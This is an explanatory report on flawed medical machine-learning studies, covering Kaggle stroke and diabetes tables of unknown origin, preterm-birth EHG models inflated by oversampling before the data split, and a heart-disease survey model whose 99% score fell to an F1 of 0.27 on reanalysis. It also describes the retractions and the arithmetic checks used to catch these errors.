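The last row gives the result for a file that contains every record twice. The second row is closer to the diabetes table, and its duplicates add only about 0.01. The true gain is probably smaller, because the people most likely to have identical rows are healthy ones with common values, whom the model would have classified correctly anyway. Duplicates on this scale raise doubts about where the table came from, but they can't by themselves explain an F1 above 0.9. The stroke table is less exposed to this problem because every row has its own identification number, so no two rows can match exactly unless someone drops that column.

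Oversampling by copying records before the split inflates F1 far more. If researchers copy the records of 50 sick patients until they match the number of healthy patients, 950, almost every sick patient in the test set also appears in the training set, and a model that memorises them has a recall of 1. If its specificity is still 0.80, its F1 is 0.91, compared with 0.80 on an equally balanced test set without the leak.

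The usual remedy is to delete exact duplicates before splitting the data. *An interpretable progressive residual network for automated multiclass diabetes diagnosis* reports removing 170 duplicate rows from a dataset with a named source, 1,000 records from a hospital laboratory in Iraq. The public file had no patient identifiers or visit dates, so a repeated row could have been either a second visit or a typing error.

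If the matching rows belong to different people, deleting them removes more patients from the class with more matches, which changes the prevalence and therefore the F1 score. If they are repeat visits, deleting them leaves in the file the same patients' other visits with slightly different values, and these can still end up in both the training and test sets. Patient identifiers would solve both problems, but only the people who collected the data can supply them.

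An unknown source is most harmful in the test data. A team could in principle train a model on invented records and still get a real measurement of its performance by testing it on well-documented patients. Shaabeth and Lafta's test on US survey patients, where the F1 fell to zero, came close to this. Without such a test, a score on either table can at most be used to compare learning methods.

Some researchers word their results that cautiously. *Learning behavior, student engagement, and academic performance in learning analytics*, a September 2026 study of students rather than patients, used a Kaggle table with no documented origin. The researchers call its provenance unverified and don't claim that the records are either real or synthetic. They removed duplicates, reducing the table from 14,003 rows to 12,469, and present their findings as relationships within the table, not as estimates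 for any group of students.

### From a teaching table to the clinic

Gibson and colleagues found 653 items that mentioned the stroke or diabetes tables. After excluding conference abstracts, theses, preprints and other unsuitable material, they had 125 peer-reviewed studies of clinical prediction models, one more than in their preprint. Of these, 103 used the stroke table, 20 used the diabetes table and one used both. The remaining study was a stroke paper that its journal had already retracted. The first authors worked in 32 countries. Because the count leaves out preprints and theses, the tables' total use must be larger.

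On average, the 125 papers reported less than one of the nine provenance items (about 7%), and some of what they reported was contradictory. The uploader of the stroke records had named no source, but according to Retraction Watch, two papers traced them to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers, another to "prestigious healthcare organizations" and another to electronic health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barnett said most of these authors were "clearly lying", though they may instead have guessed or copied a claim from an earlier paper.

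Many authors intended their models for use with patients. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers, roughly 85 papers in total, made practical recommendations. Eleven models became computer or phone tools, and two of them, both stroke risk calculators, were still online when the study came out. One paper made clinical recommendations despite acknowledging that its data had no known source.

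Gibson and colleagues found evidence that three models had reached clinical practice. Retraction Watch describes three such claims. One paper stated that a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third that its authors were deploying their model in a local heart clinic. These statements come from the developers and don't show how many patients the models affected or whether any were harmed. A medical device patent held by the California Institute of Technology and the University of Southern California cites another model. None of the 125 studies turned up in policy documents.

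The models most often reached a wider readership through review articles. Gibson and colleagues found 86 reviews that cited the models, and Barnett told Retraction Watch that this has "a kind of laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. In the stroke literature, for example, Asadi and colleagues list their Kaggle studies alongside three that used electronic health records and two that used disease registries, as if Kaggle were another kind of clinical source, and they treat the mix as a sign of varied approaches. When several of these studies use the same dataset, a review also counts the same stroke records several times, as though they were separate evidence.

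People also repost tables under new names. In January 2026 someone posted a *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026) on Mendeley Data, another repository. Its description starts with the same columns as the Kaggle table (an identification number, gender, age, hypertension, heart disease), so it is probably a copy with "clinical" added to the title. *A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) combines three Kaggle datasets, one of them on stroke, into 143,960 "patient records". A researcher who downloads the merged file has to trace three origins and will find it harder to check for duplicates against the older tables.

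### How authors, Kaggle and journals responded

When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, one author, Naeem Ramzan, defended the stroke table by citing 25 other articles that had used it. Ramzan wrote that the table's continued presence in the literature showed it was "a commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation".

This argument has some merit, because computer scientists need shared datasets to compare methods, and a comparison can be fair even if the records are artificial. But the title of Ramzan's paper also refers to the "identification of key risk factors for stroke", which is a claim about people. The 25 further papers that use the same table add no evidence for that claim.

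The stroke table is also a poor benchmark because nobody knows the right answer or the best achievable score. Invented data are useful for comparing methods when the generator is public, because both are then known. The table is also too small to separate similar models reliably, since a random 20% of it contains only about 50 strokes. If 100 teams each tested a model with a true recall of 0.80 on their own random 50 strokes, the luckiest would find 46 or 47 and could report a recall of 0.92 or more. Over a hundred papers use this table, so some of the differences between their scores are bound to be due to chance.

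*Scientific Reports* retracted the paper on 13 April 2026. The editors write in *Retraction Note* (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) that the authors could not provide any further information about the provenance or accuracy of the data, and that they no longer have confidence in the results. They do not allege fabrication. All five authors disagreed with the retraction. On 26 May the journal published a notice retracting another stroke paper, *Retraction Note* (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, 2026), and both authors of that paper also disagreed. A June notice, quoted in *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (Smut Clyde, 2026), retracted a paper that had used both the stroke and the diabetes tables. QUT had counted seven retractions by 10 July.

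Gibson and Barnett wanted journals to attach an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers, to each of the papers. Springer Nature, which publishes *Scientific Reports*, said in May that it would decide case by case and give authors time to respond. Elsevier and MDPI, which published nine and eleven of the papers respectively, said they would investigate or were already doing so.

Kaggle declined to remove the tables. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that they do not violate its terms of service and that it relies on its users to report where data come from. The spokesperson said synthetic data are "entirely legitimate" on the site but are for benchmarking and development, "not as primary evidence for medical research or decision-making". Kaggle's critics agree with that limit, but users can only observe it if they know which tables are synthetic, and the uploader of the diabetes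 table presented it as health records. A Kaggle representative told Gibson that the company was working on ways to make synthetic data easier to recognise. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped develop the provenance guidelines, thinks repositories can't control how people use their data but should document the data better.

Kaggle did remove a different stroke dataset, after a copyright complaint. It was a folder of 1,024 face photographs that supposedly showed people who had had a stroke. Many of them showed Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with another cause, and others showed Sylvester Stallone, George Clooney and Angelina Jolie. A December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* had used the folder to train a system for detecting strokes in real time. Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle did not remove it. Barnett then matched four of the pictures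 to an article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* and alerted the journal, which complained to Kaggle. Kaggle had removed the folder by July, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*. *Scientific Reports* had retracted the paper on 29 June, but at least two other papers published in 2026 used the same pictures.

Removing a dataset may not end its use. An earlier Kaggle collection of children's faces with unverified autism labels had appeared in more than 90 papers by December 2025, according to Dominy (2026) in *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset*. Smut Clyde reports that its creator moved it to another site after Kaggle took it down, while other users posted copies and enlarged versions. Dominy's interviewees would prefer that journals block such data. Felix Ritchie, who developed a widely used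 framework for safe data access, proposes a register of validated datasets and would have journals reject papers that use anything else. Applied strictly, that rule would also exclude honest work on learning methods, which doesn't need real patients, so it makes most sense for papers that claim to predict disease.

The stroke table was still online when Retraction Watch returned to the story in the summer of 2026, and new models using it were still appearing. In early July, one preprint justified using the table by calling it "widely adopted" and noting that more than 100 research articles had used it, a figure taken from Gibson and colleagues' study.

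Barnett's team is planning an audit of 100 Kaggle datasets to find out how many are suitable for medical research. If they draw the 100 at random, the result will be accurate to within about ten percentage points, enough to answer Barnett's question of whether the problem is enormous or the team was "just unlucky".

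## Preterm birth: artificial cases created before the data were split

The Term-Preterm Electrohysterogram Database has almost all the documentation that the Kaggle tables lack, including a named hospital, dates, a recording protocol and stated reasons for excluding patients. From 2013 on, researchers used it to report near-perfect predictions of preterm birth, but many of them had made the mistake of creating artificial preterm cases before dividing the data into training and test sets. When Vandewiele and colleagues repeated the published methods but divided the data first, the scores fell most of the way to chance level.

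### The recordings

About one in ten births is preterm, meaning that it comes before 37 completed weeks of pregnancy. An electrohysterogram records the electrical activity of the uterus through electrodes on the mother's abdomen. Researchers hope that this activity changes well before an early labour, so that a half-hour recording at a routine check-up could give weeks of warning.

PhysioNet's *Term-Preterm EHG Database* (2012), a page on a public archive of medical recordings, describes 300 recordings, each from a different pregnancy. The University Medical Centre in Ljubljana, Slovenia, made the recordings between 1997 and 2005. Each lasts 30 minutes and has three channels, taken from four electrodes around the navel.

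| Time of recording | Term | Preterm |
|---|---|---|
| Before week 26 | 143 | 19 |
| Week 26 or later | 119 | 19 |
| Total | 262 | 38 |

The women were a sample of the general population. The database's creators chose the 300 recordings from almost 1,300 and left out every pregnancy that ended in induced labour or a caesarean section. A clinic could not exclude those pregnancies, because nobody knows at week 23 how a pregnancy will end.

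With 38 preterm births in 300, the prevalence is 12.7%. A rule that flags no one has an accuracy of 87.3%, and a rule that flags everyone has an F1 of 0.22.

### From no preterm births found to nearly all of them

Fergus, Cheung and colleagues (2013), in *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning*, summarised each recording with four numbers describing the signal's strength, frequency and irregularity. They trained nine learning methods on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. Eight of the nine found no preterm births. The ninth, a decision tree, had a recall of 0.29, and no method had an AUROC above 0.61.

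The researchers blamed the shortage of preterm cases and used SMOTE to raise their number from 38 to 262, matching the number of term cases. The best AUROC rose to 0.89. They then added clinical information such as age, weight and smoking, which required dropping incomplete records and left 19 preterm and 150 term cases. After they balanced the classes again at 150 each, the best AUROC was 0.95, with a recall of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.90.

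The number of preterm records in the test sets can be worked out from the published scores. On the original data, the decision tree's recall is 0.2857, or 2/7, and 7 preterm records remain when 31 of the 38 are used for training. After SMOTE, every recall and specificity is a multiple of 1/52. The tree's recall of 0.9038, for example, is 47/52. That test set therefore had 52 preterm records, although the whole database has only 38. The last recall, 0.9666, is 29/30, but it comes from a dataset with only 19 real preterm cases.

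The F1 scores in this table are calculated from those fractions.

| Test | Preterm and term records in the test | Recall | Specificity | F1 | F1 (everyone flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, decision tree | 7 and 52 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| After SMOTE, decision tree | 52 and 52 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| After SMOTE, with clinical data, polynomial classifier | 30 and 30 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

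Part of the rise in the tree's F1 from 0.25 to 0.87 comes from the larger share of preterm cases in the test set. With the same recall and specificity but the real prevalence of 12.7%, its F1 would be 0.58. The rest of the rise is unlikely to come only from a change in how readily the model flags patients, because its AUROC also rose, from 0.60 to 0.89.

Mixing real and artificial records also led the researchers to misjudge what their model had learned. When they used clinical information alone, the best AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.55, which they took as a sign that the electrical signals mattered. But the recalls in that experiment are multiples of 1/7 and several error rates equal 38/300, so it seems to have used the original, unbalanced records, even though the text describes balancing. If so, the comparison removed both the electrical signals and the artificial patients, and the drop can't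 be attributed to the signals alone.

Later studies also reported high scores after oversampling. *Prediction of Preterm Delivery from Unbalanced EHG Database* (2022) lists a recall of 91.2%, a specificity of 94.5% and an accuracy of 92.7% for Hussain and colleagues. A 2018 study by Jager and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.994 with ADASYN, a method related to SMOTE that also creates artificial cases.

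### How the answer gets into the training data

To balance 262 term records, SMOTE must add 224 artificial preterm records to the 38 real ones, so about 85% of the preterm class (224 of 262) is artificial. A random 80/20 split puts about 52 preterm records into the test set, and on average only 7 or 8 of them come from real pregnancies.

SMOTE creates each artificial record on a line between two real ones, its parents. Each record has a one in five chance of landing in the test set, so both parents of an artificial test record will be there too only about one time in 25. In the other 96% of cases, the model has trained on at least one parent. When a real record is in the test set, the model has almost always trained on at least one artificial record calculated from it. SMOTE uses each real record as the starting point for about six artificial ones, and the chance that all six are also in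 the test set is far below one in a thousand.

An invented example shows the effect on a score. Suppose each record has two features, and the model is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new record the label of the closest training record. The dataset has three real preterm records, P1 to P3, and two real term records, T1 and T2. SMOTE creates three artificial preterm records, S1 to S3, between P1 and P2, at λ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6. The split then puts P1 and S2 in the test set.

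| Record | Label | Features | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Preterm | (2.0, 6.0) | Test |
| P2 | Preterm | (6.0, 2.0) | Training |
| P3 | Preterm | (7.0, 3.0) | Training |
| T1 | Term | (2.5, 6.5) | Training |
| T2 | Term | (5.5, 1.5) | Training |
| S1 (λ = 0.1) | Preterm, artificial | (2.4, 5.6) | Training |
| S2 (λ = 0.5) | Preterm, artificial | (4.0, 4.0) | Test |
| S3 (λ = 0.6) | Preterm, artificial | (4.4, 3.6) | Training |

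The closest training record to P1 is S1, and the closest to S2 is S3, each at a distance of 0.57. The model therefore classifies both P1 and S2 as preterm, so recall is 2 out of 2.

Splitting the data first puts P1 in the test set before SMOTE runs, so SMOTE can only place artificial records between P2 and P3, all more than 5 units from P1. The closest training record to P1 is then T1, at 0.71 units, and the model classifies P1 as term, so recall is 0 out of 1. The model classified P1 correctly the first time only because S1 had been calculated from P1.

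A leaky test could give a high score even if the features were random numbers unrelated to birth. The problem also tends to grow with the number of features. When records have many features, unrelated records are usually all about equally far apart, while an artificial record created a tenth of the way from one parent to the other is only a tenth of the parents' distance from the first. Studies that extracted more features from the signal therefore made the artificial records easier to match with their parents, whether or not those features contained any information about the uterus.

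The error isn't confined to pregnancy. It turns up again in survey data on heart disease and in medical imaging.

### Repeating the published studies

Vandewiele and colleagues posted their critique as a preprint in January 2020, and *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* published it in 2021. They used two artificial datasets to show that oversampling before splitting the data biases the results. They then rebuilt the published studies' methods and applied them to the Ljubljana recordings.

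Rebuilding the studies was important because researchers often don't report when they oversampled. Vandewiele and colleagues could reach the near-perfect scores only by oversampling the whole dataset before splitting it. According to Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, the team reproduced 11 papers this way and concluded that early oversampling was the most likely cause of the papers' results. (Kovács worked on both the reproduction study and the 2023 paper.) The reconstructions can't prove what the original code did, but it is hard to dismiss one explanation that accounts for 11 implausible results.

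The best-known correction is to the 2018 study by Jager and colleagues. Jayakody, Jayasooriya and colleagues (2025) recount in *Spectrotemporal Feature Extraction in EHG Signals and Tocograms* that its AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.624 when the oversampling was done after the split. Guessing would give 0.5. Pirnar, Jager and Geršak (2024), in *Peak amplitude of the normalized power spectrum of the electromyogram*, put the realistic AUROCs of the re-evaluated methods at around 0.65. Jager and Geršak, who co-wrote the 2018 study, now call oversampling before the split a significant methodological flaw.

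Vandewiele and colleagues found that oversampling could still improve predictions when they applied it only to the training data. They found that adding the electrical features to the clinical information could also help. These gains were modest, far smaller than the jump from 0.62 to 0.99.

### Checking a score without the code

Rebuilding 11 methods takes a lot of work, but a reader can often find the same problem with arithmetic, as in the stroke papers. The calculation is simpler when a paper gives specificity, because accuracy is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of patients with and without the condition. If p is the share with the condition, then

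accuracy = p × recall + (1 − p) × specificity

and therefore

p = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − recall)

For the result by Hussain and colleagues, this gives (0.945 − 0.927) / (0.945 − 0.912), or 0.55. Allowing for rounding, between 51% and 58% of the test records were preterm. With the same recall and specificity, accuracy on the real database would have been 94.1%, higher than the reported 92.7%.

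Fazekas and Kovács turned this kind of reasoning into an exact test that requires no statistical judgement. With 38 preterm and 262 term records, a model can have anywhere from 0 to 38 true positives and from 0 to 262 true negatives, so there are 39 × 263 = 10,257 possible confusion matrices. A computer can check whether any of them gives the published scores after rounding. If none does, either the scores are wrong or the experiment was not the one described.

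Their worked example is a 2017 paper by Acharya and colleagues, which reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a recall of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733 from five-fold cross-validation. Acharya and colleagues describe oversampling the preterm class to 244 records, but it is unclear whether they also used the artificial records for testing.

If the researchers added up the counts from all five parts of the data, or folds, the scores can't come from the original 38 preterm records. Finding 34 of those records gives a recall of 0.895 and finding 35 gives 0.921, so no whole number gives the reported 0.9139.

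The researchers may instead have averaged the scores from the five folds, which allows more values. The averages then also depend on how many preterm records each fold contained, which the researchers didn't report. Fazekas and Kovács listed all 918 ways to spread 38 preterm and 262 term records over five folds. For each, they used integer programming, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of conditions, to look for counts that would give all three averages. They found no such counts for any of the 918.

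With 244 preterm records, there are about 2.6 million ways to fill the folds, and the 962nd that they tried matched. It is an odd one, with a fold of 100 preterm records and a single term record, which a random split would never produce in practice. But the pooled counts offer a much simpler match:

| Score | Counts with 244 preterm and 262 term records | Value | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 223 / 244 | 0.9139 | 0.9139 |
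| Specificity | 255 / 262 | 0.9733 | 0.9733 |
| Accuracy | 478 / 506 | 0.9447 | 0.9447 |

These counts give an F1 of 0.94, but the recall of 0.9139 is a product of the leak. At least 206 of the 244 preterm records are artificial. Correcting for prevalence addresses only the balanced test set, so the corrected F1 of 0.87, which would be an excellent result for preterm birth, is still far too high.

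The test is available in mlscorecheck, a free Python package. Its documentation, under *Preterm delivery prediction from electrohysterogram signals (TPEHG dataset)*, describes a version with the class counts of 38 and 262 already filled in. The user enters the published scores, the rounding error, the number of folds and the number of repetitions. For the 2017 scores, the function reports an inconsistency.

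A contradiction is certain, but its cause can't be determined from the contradiction alone and may be a typing error or an unusual way of averaging. Fazekas and Kovács also tested influential papers on skin lesions. In one of them, the contradictions disappeared once they took into account that the researchers had weighted each class's scores by the size of the class.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the test can't detect a leak that leaves the number of test records unchanged. If researchers oversampled the whole dataset but tested only on the 300 real recordings, their scores would pass and still be inflated. The same is true if they used the test data to choose their features. The test is also weaker when a paper gives few decimals or repeats its cross-validation many times, because more combinations then fit the reported scores.

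The package also can't check an F1 score averaged over folds, though it can check one calculated from pooled counts. For fold averages, it handles only accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and specificity). It can't check an AUROC at all, because a single confusion matrix doesn't determine one. The only way to refute Jager and colleagues' 0.994 was to run the method again.

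### What the recordings have yielded since

Most later studies cite the critique and split their data before oversampling, yet their AUROCs still range from 0.49 to above 0.99. Other forms of data leakage account for some of this variation.

Feature selection can also inflate performance when it uses the test records. Pirnar and colleagues describe a 2022 model with more than 200 features that reached an AUROC of 0.97 when the features were selected using the whole dataset, including the test records. Without the selection step, its AUROC was 0.70. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* (2022) warns about oversampling before the data are split and reports an AUROC of 0.945 and an F1 of 0.80. This F1 is the maximum over possible thresholds for the best of several resampling strategies, and its standard deviation was 0.14. The best strategy did not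 resample the training data for the final model.

Cutting recordings into segments can also cause a leak. A smaller dataset from the same hospital has 13 preterm and 13 term recordings, so it needs no oversampling, but 26 recordings are very few. Jayakody and colleagues divided them into short segments and treated each as a separate sample with its recording's label. They reported an accuracy of 97.3% and an AUROC of 0.999. If segments of the same recording are in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the recording, much as it can recognise the parent of an artificial case.

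In August 2026, several of the same researchers published a stricter test on the same 26 recordings, *Empirical mode decomposition and interpretable machine learning for preterm birth classification* (Tilakarathna, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026). They kept all segments of a recording in the same fold, used no oversampling and made one prediction per recording. Accuracy was 0.83, F1 0.80 and AUROC 0.82. Labelling every recording preterm would give an F1 of 0.67 on these balanced data. The features differ from those of the 2025 paper, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the split. Even an F1 of 0.80 may be too high, because it comes from the best of several combinations of signal component, segment type and classifier. The 26 recordings also come from only 18 pregnancies, and the public files don't show which recordings share a pregnancy, so the same woman may appear in both training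 and test sets.

Careful studies of the larger database report lower results, but these vary. *Predicting preterm births from electrohysterogram recordings via deep learning* (2023) describes a neural network, built to avoid leakage, for recordings made around week 31. Pirnar and colleagues list its AUROC as 0.78 with clinical data included, and list another deep-learning model from the same year at 0.58. Their own method has an AUROC of 0.81 using one feature, the height of the strongest peak in a low frequency band (0.125 to 0.575 Hz), and 0.86 when a second feature, related to the mother's heartbeat, is added. They used only later recordings and, unlike earlier studies, included women whose labour was induced or who had a caesarean.

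The 2024 study oversampled after the split, but its choice of frequency band is a weak point. The team had proposed that band in an earlier study of the same recordings, where the feature separated preterm from term recordings better than any other they tried. The test records had therefore already influenced the choice of feature before the 2024 study split the data.

The most pessimistic result comes from Adetunji (2026), *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction*, which used all 300 recordings, calculated 92 features from the values supplied with the database, and based every preparation step on the training data alone. The AUROC was 0.493, no better than guessing. For recordings after week 26, the group in which Pirnar and colleagues found their signal, it was 0.469. The model could give no prediction, and did so in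 73% of cases. Its remaining predictions were right 62% of the time. The relevant comparison is with predicting a term birth for every woman, which is right for 87% of those in the database, but the paper instead presents the 62% as 4.9 times the prevalence.

The recordings may still contain information about preterm birth. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.467 to 0.520 for the AUROC, which looks too narrow. With only 38 preterm cases, the usual formula gives a margin of about ±0.10, so a true AUROC of 0.58 would be consistent with the result. Adetunji also tried only one learning method, logistic regression, and the supplied features do not include the low-frequency peak that Pirnar and colleagues use.

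New recordings would show whether that peak predicts preterm birth or only fits the women in whom the team found it. So far, all of these results come from women who gave birth at one hospital in Ljubljana, and none of the models has been externally validated.

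## Heart disease: a 99% result from US survey data and its re-analysis

The preterm birth studies had only 38 real cases, but the same mistake can inflate the results of a study with thousands. In *Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, Iacobescu, Marina and colleagues (2024) used the answers of 306,939 people in a US government health survey, 24,803 of whom had heart disease. They reported an accuracy of 99.06% and an F1 score of 0.99. Critics objected that the data had been resampled before being split into training and test sets. When the authors reran their models in response, the winning model's F1 for heart disease was only 0.27.

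### The survey and the published result

The data come from the 2021 edition of the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a yearly telephone survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so their origin is clear, unlike that of the Kaggle stroke table. The researchers used 17 answers per person, on topics such as age group, general health, diabetes, smoking and diet, and calculated body mass index from height and weight. The survey asks about diagnoses that people already have, so a model trained on it recognises existing disease and does not forecast it. Tangprasert, Chantasen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the 2020 edition in *Explainable Machine Learning for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction Using BRFSS Health Indicators*.

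The researchers balanced the classes with SMOTE-ENN, which Batista, Prati and Monard (2004) introduced in *A Study of the Behavior of Several Methods* as a way to balance training data. It adds a cleaning step to SMOTE, edited nearest neighbours (ENN), which deletes records that resemble the other class. In the standard Python code, by Lemaitre and Aridas, SMOTE runs first and ENN then cleans both classes. By default, ENN checks three neighbours (documentation for imbalanced-ensemble's *EditedNearestNeighbours*) and keeps a record only if they all share its class (imblearn documentation).

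The paper gives the class sizes before and after SMOTE-ENN. The middle row here assumes that SMOTE made the classes equal before ENN ran.

| | No heart disease | Heart disease | Share with heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 282,136 | 24,803 | 8.1% |
| After SMOTE | 282,136 | 282,136 | 50% |
| After ENN | 195,926 | 276,559 | 58.5% |

At least 91% of the final heart disease records are artificial, since the survey has only 24,803 real ones.

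The paper describes splitting the data 70:30 after these steps. The best of seven models was k-nearest neighbours with k = 2, which labels a person by the two most similar people in the training data. It scored 0.99 on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, all weighted averages over the two classes. The other models scored between 0.84 and 0.95. The paper's comparison table lists an earlier study of the same survey edition with an accuracy of 79%. Iacobescu and colleagues credited their improvement to SMOTE-ENN and careful tuning, and called the result a new benchmark.

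### The re-analysis

In January 2026 the same journal published a critique by six Rutgers University researchers, *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues, 2026). They rebuilt the analysis in three ways. The first applied SMOTE-ENN before splitting the data, as the original paper had. The second split the data first and applied SMOTE-ENN only to the training data. The third also split the data first, but then removed healthy people's records from the training data until the classes were balanced.

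| Accuracy | As published | Reconstruction | SMOTE-ENN in training only | Undersampling in training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Confining SMOTE-ENN to the training data lowered accuracy by 8 to 17 points. The reconstruction by Eltawil and colleagues matched the published scores to within three points for three of the models, but its error rate for k-nearest neighbours was 8%, against 1% in the original. The order of steps they reconstructed therefore does not fully explain the published score of 0.99.

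Eltawil and colleagues call the corrected accuracies realistic because they resemble those of other studies. All of them are below the 92% that a rule predicting "no heart disease" for everyone would achieve in the survey. A model can be less accurate than this rule and still be more useful, because the rule detects no one with heart disease. At this prevalence, a model with 77% accuracy could have an F1 anywhere from 0, if it detects no one with heart disease, to 0.41, if it detects everyone who has it. The critique's results table doesn't include precision, recall or F1, so readers can't tell from it whether the corrected models are useful.

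### The corrected F1 scores

Iacobescu, Marina and colleagues (2026) published the missing scores two days later in *Reply to Eltawil et al. Comment on Iacobescu et al*. They split the data first, resampled only the training part, and tested on 30% of the real survey records.

The last column of this table estimates the F1 scores the same models would get if 58.5% of the test records had heart disease. The estimates use the F1 formula, with each model's specificity calculated from its accuracy and recall.

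| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | AUROC | F1 | F1 at 58.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.815 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.808 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Neural network | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.803 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.790 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.714 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
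| Naive Bayes | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.770 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Everyone flagged | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.15 | 0.74 |

All six models do better than flagging everyone as having heart disease, so the survey answers help predict it. About 7,400 of the roughly 92,000 people in the test set have the disease. XGBoost finds about 3,500 of them and raises about 9,900 false alarms. K-nearest neighbours finds slightly fewer and raises about 14,400 false alarms, so there is no reason to prefer it to XGBoost.

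These F1 scores may be somewhat lower than the models could achieve. Each decision threshold was chosen to maximise F1 on the resampled training data, where people with heart disease are in the majority. That threshold is probably too low for the survey, where 92% of people do not have heart disease.

### How SMOTE-ENN made the test easier

Because the data were resampled before the split, the test set had a higher share of people with heart disease, lacked many of the healthy people who were hardest to classify, and included artificial patients related to those in the training data.

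The effect of the changed mix is the easiest to estimate. The corrected k-nearest-neighbours model has a recall of 0.46 and a specificity of about 0.83. At the survey's prevalence its F1 is 0.27. At 58.5% it would be

F1 = 2 × 0.585 × 0.46 / (0.585 × 1.46 + 0.415 × 0.17) = 0.58

and its precision would rise from 0.20 to 0.79. The new mix would also nearly reverse the ranking of the models. XGBoost has the highest F1 on the real survey but would come second to last, while naive Bayes would move from last place to a tie for first, because models that flag freely do well when most people are sick.

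The change in prevalence matters much less for a nearly perfect model. A model with recall and specificity of 0.99 would have an F1 of 0.94 at the survey's real prevalence. For F1 to rise from 0.58 to 0.99, the model must have classified the people in the test set far more accurately than it classifies real survey respondents.

One reason is that ENN deleted 86,210 healthy people, 31% of the total, but only 5,577 records from the heart disease class, or 2%. After SMOTE added many artificial heart patients to the data, many healthy people who were old or had diabetes had at least one artificial patient among their three nearest neighbours, so ENN deleted them. Deleting these people from the training data can give a model a cleaner boundary to learn, but deleting them from the test data removes the people most likely to cause false alarms. The corrected k-nearest-neighbours model would wrongly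 flag about 48,000 of the 282,136 healthy people, far fewer than ENN deleted. If four-fifths of those 48,000 were among the deleted, specificity would rise from 0.83 to 0.95.

Cleaning the data with ENN especially favours k-nearest neighbours. ENN keeps a record only if its three nearest neighbours share its class, and a model with k = 2 then classifies the record by its two nearest neighbours in the training data. ENN has therefore already removed most of the records this model would get wrong, which would explain why it ranked first in the original analysis but had the lowest AUROC in the corrected one.

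It may also explain why the reconstruction reached only 0.92. Which people count as neighbours depends on the scale of the measurements. Before scaling, a difference of 20 kilograms outweighs a different yes-or-no answer, but after scaling to a range of 0 to 1 the reverse is true. Iacobescu and colleagues list scaling before SMOTE-ENN in their study design but after it in their detailed description, which Eltawil and colleagues followed. If the original code scaled the data first, ENN and the model would have used the same neighbours, and the model would have made fewer errors. Neither team reports testing this.

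A diabetes study using data from the same survey programme also suggests that ENN raises the reported accuracy. *Detecting High-Risk Factors and Early Diagnosis of Diabetes Using Machine Learning Methods* (2022) reports 98.4% accuracy for k-nearest neighbours with SMOTE-ENN, while SMOTE alone gave results close to those of earlier studies. The researchers concluded that SMOTE-ENN is the more powerful method. If they also applied ENN to the test data, it may have raised accuracy only by making the test easier.

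The artificial patients also raised the score, through the leakage already described for preterm birth. SMOTE created about ten artificial patients for each real one, calculating each from two real patients. With a 70:30 split, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the two real patients used to calculate an artificial patient in the test set is in the training data. Roughly half of the artificial patients in the training data were calculated from at least one real patient in the test set.

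The published accuracy shows that the model did unusually well even on real heart patients. An accuracy of 99.06% means about 1,330 errors in a test set of 141,700 records. At least about 5,800 of those records came from real people with heart disease, so even if every error was a missed real patient, the model found more than three-quarters of them. The corrected model finds 46%. If ENN had deleted 5,577 real patients, all of whom the corrected model misses, excluding them would raise that figure only to 59%. The rest of the gap is consistent with leakage, because most real patients in the test set had several artificial records derived from theirs in the training data.

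Artificial patients may also have been distinguishable from real ones. SMOTE can turn a yes-or-no answer stored as 1 or 0 into 0.4, which no real respondent could have given. The original SMOTE paper included a variant for mixed data of this kind, as Intharah and colleagues note, but the heart disease paper mentions only SMOTE-ENN. Unless the software rounded the values, a model could have learned to predict heart disease from the presence of fractions.

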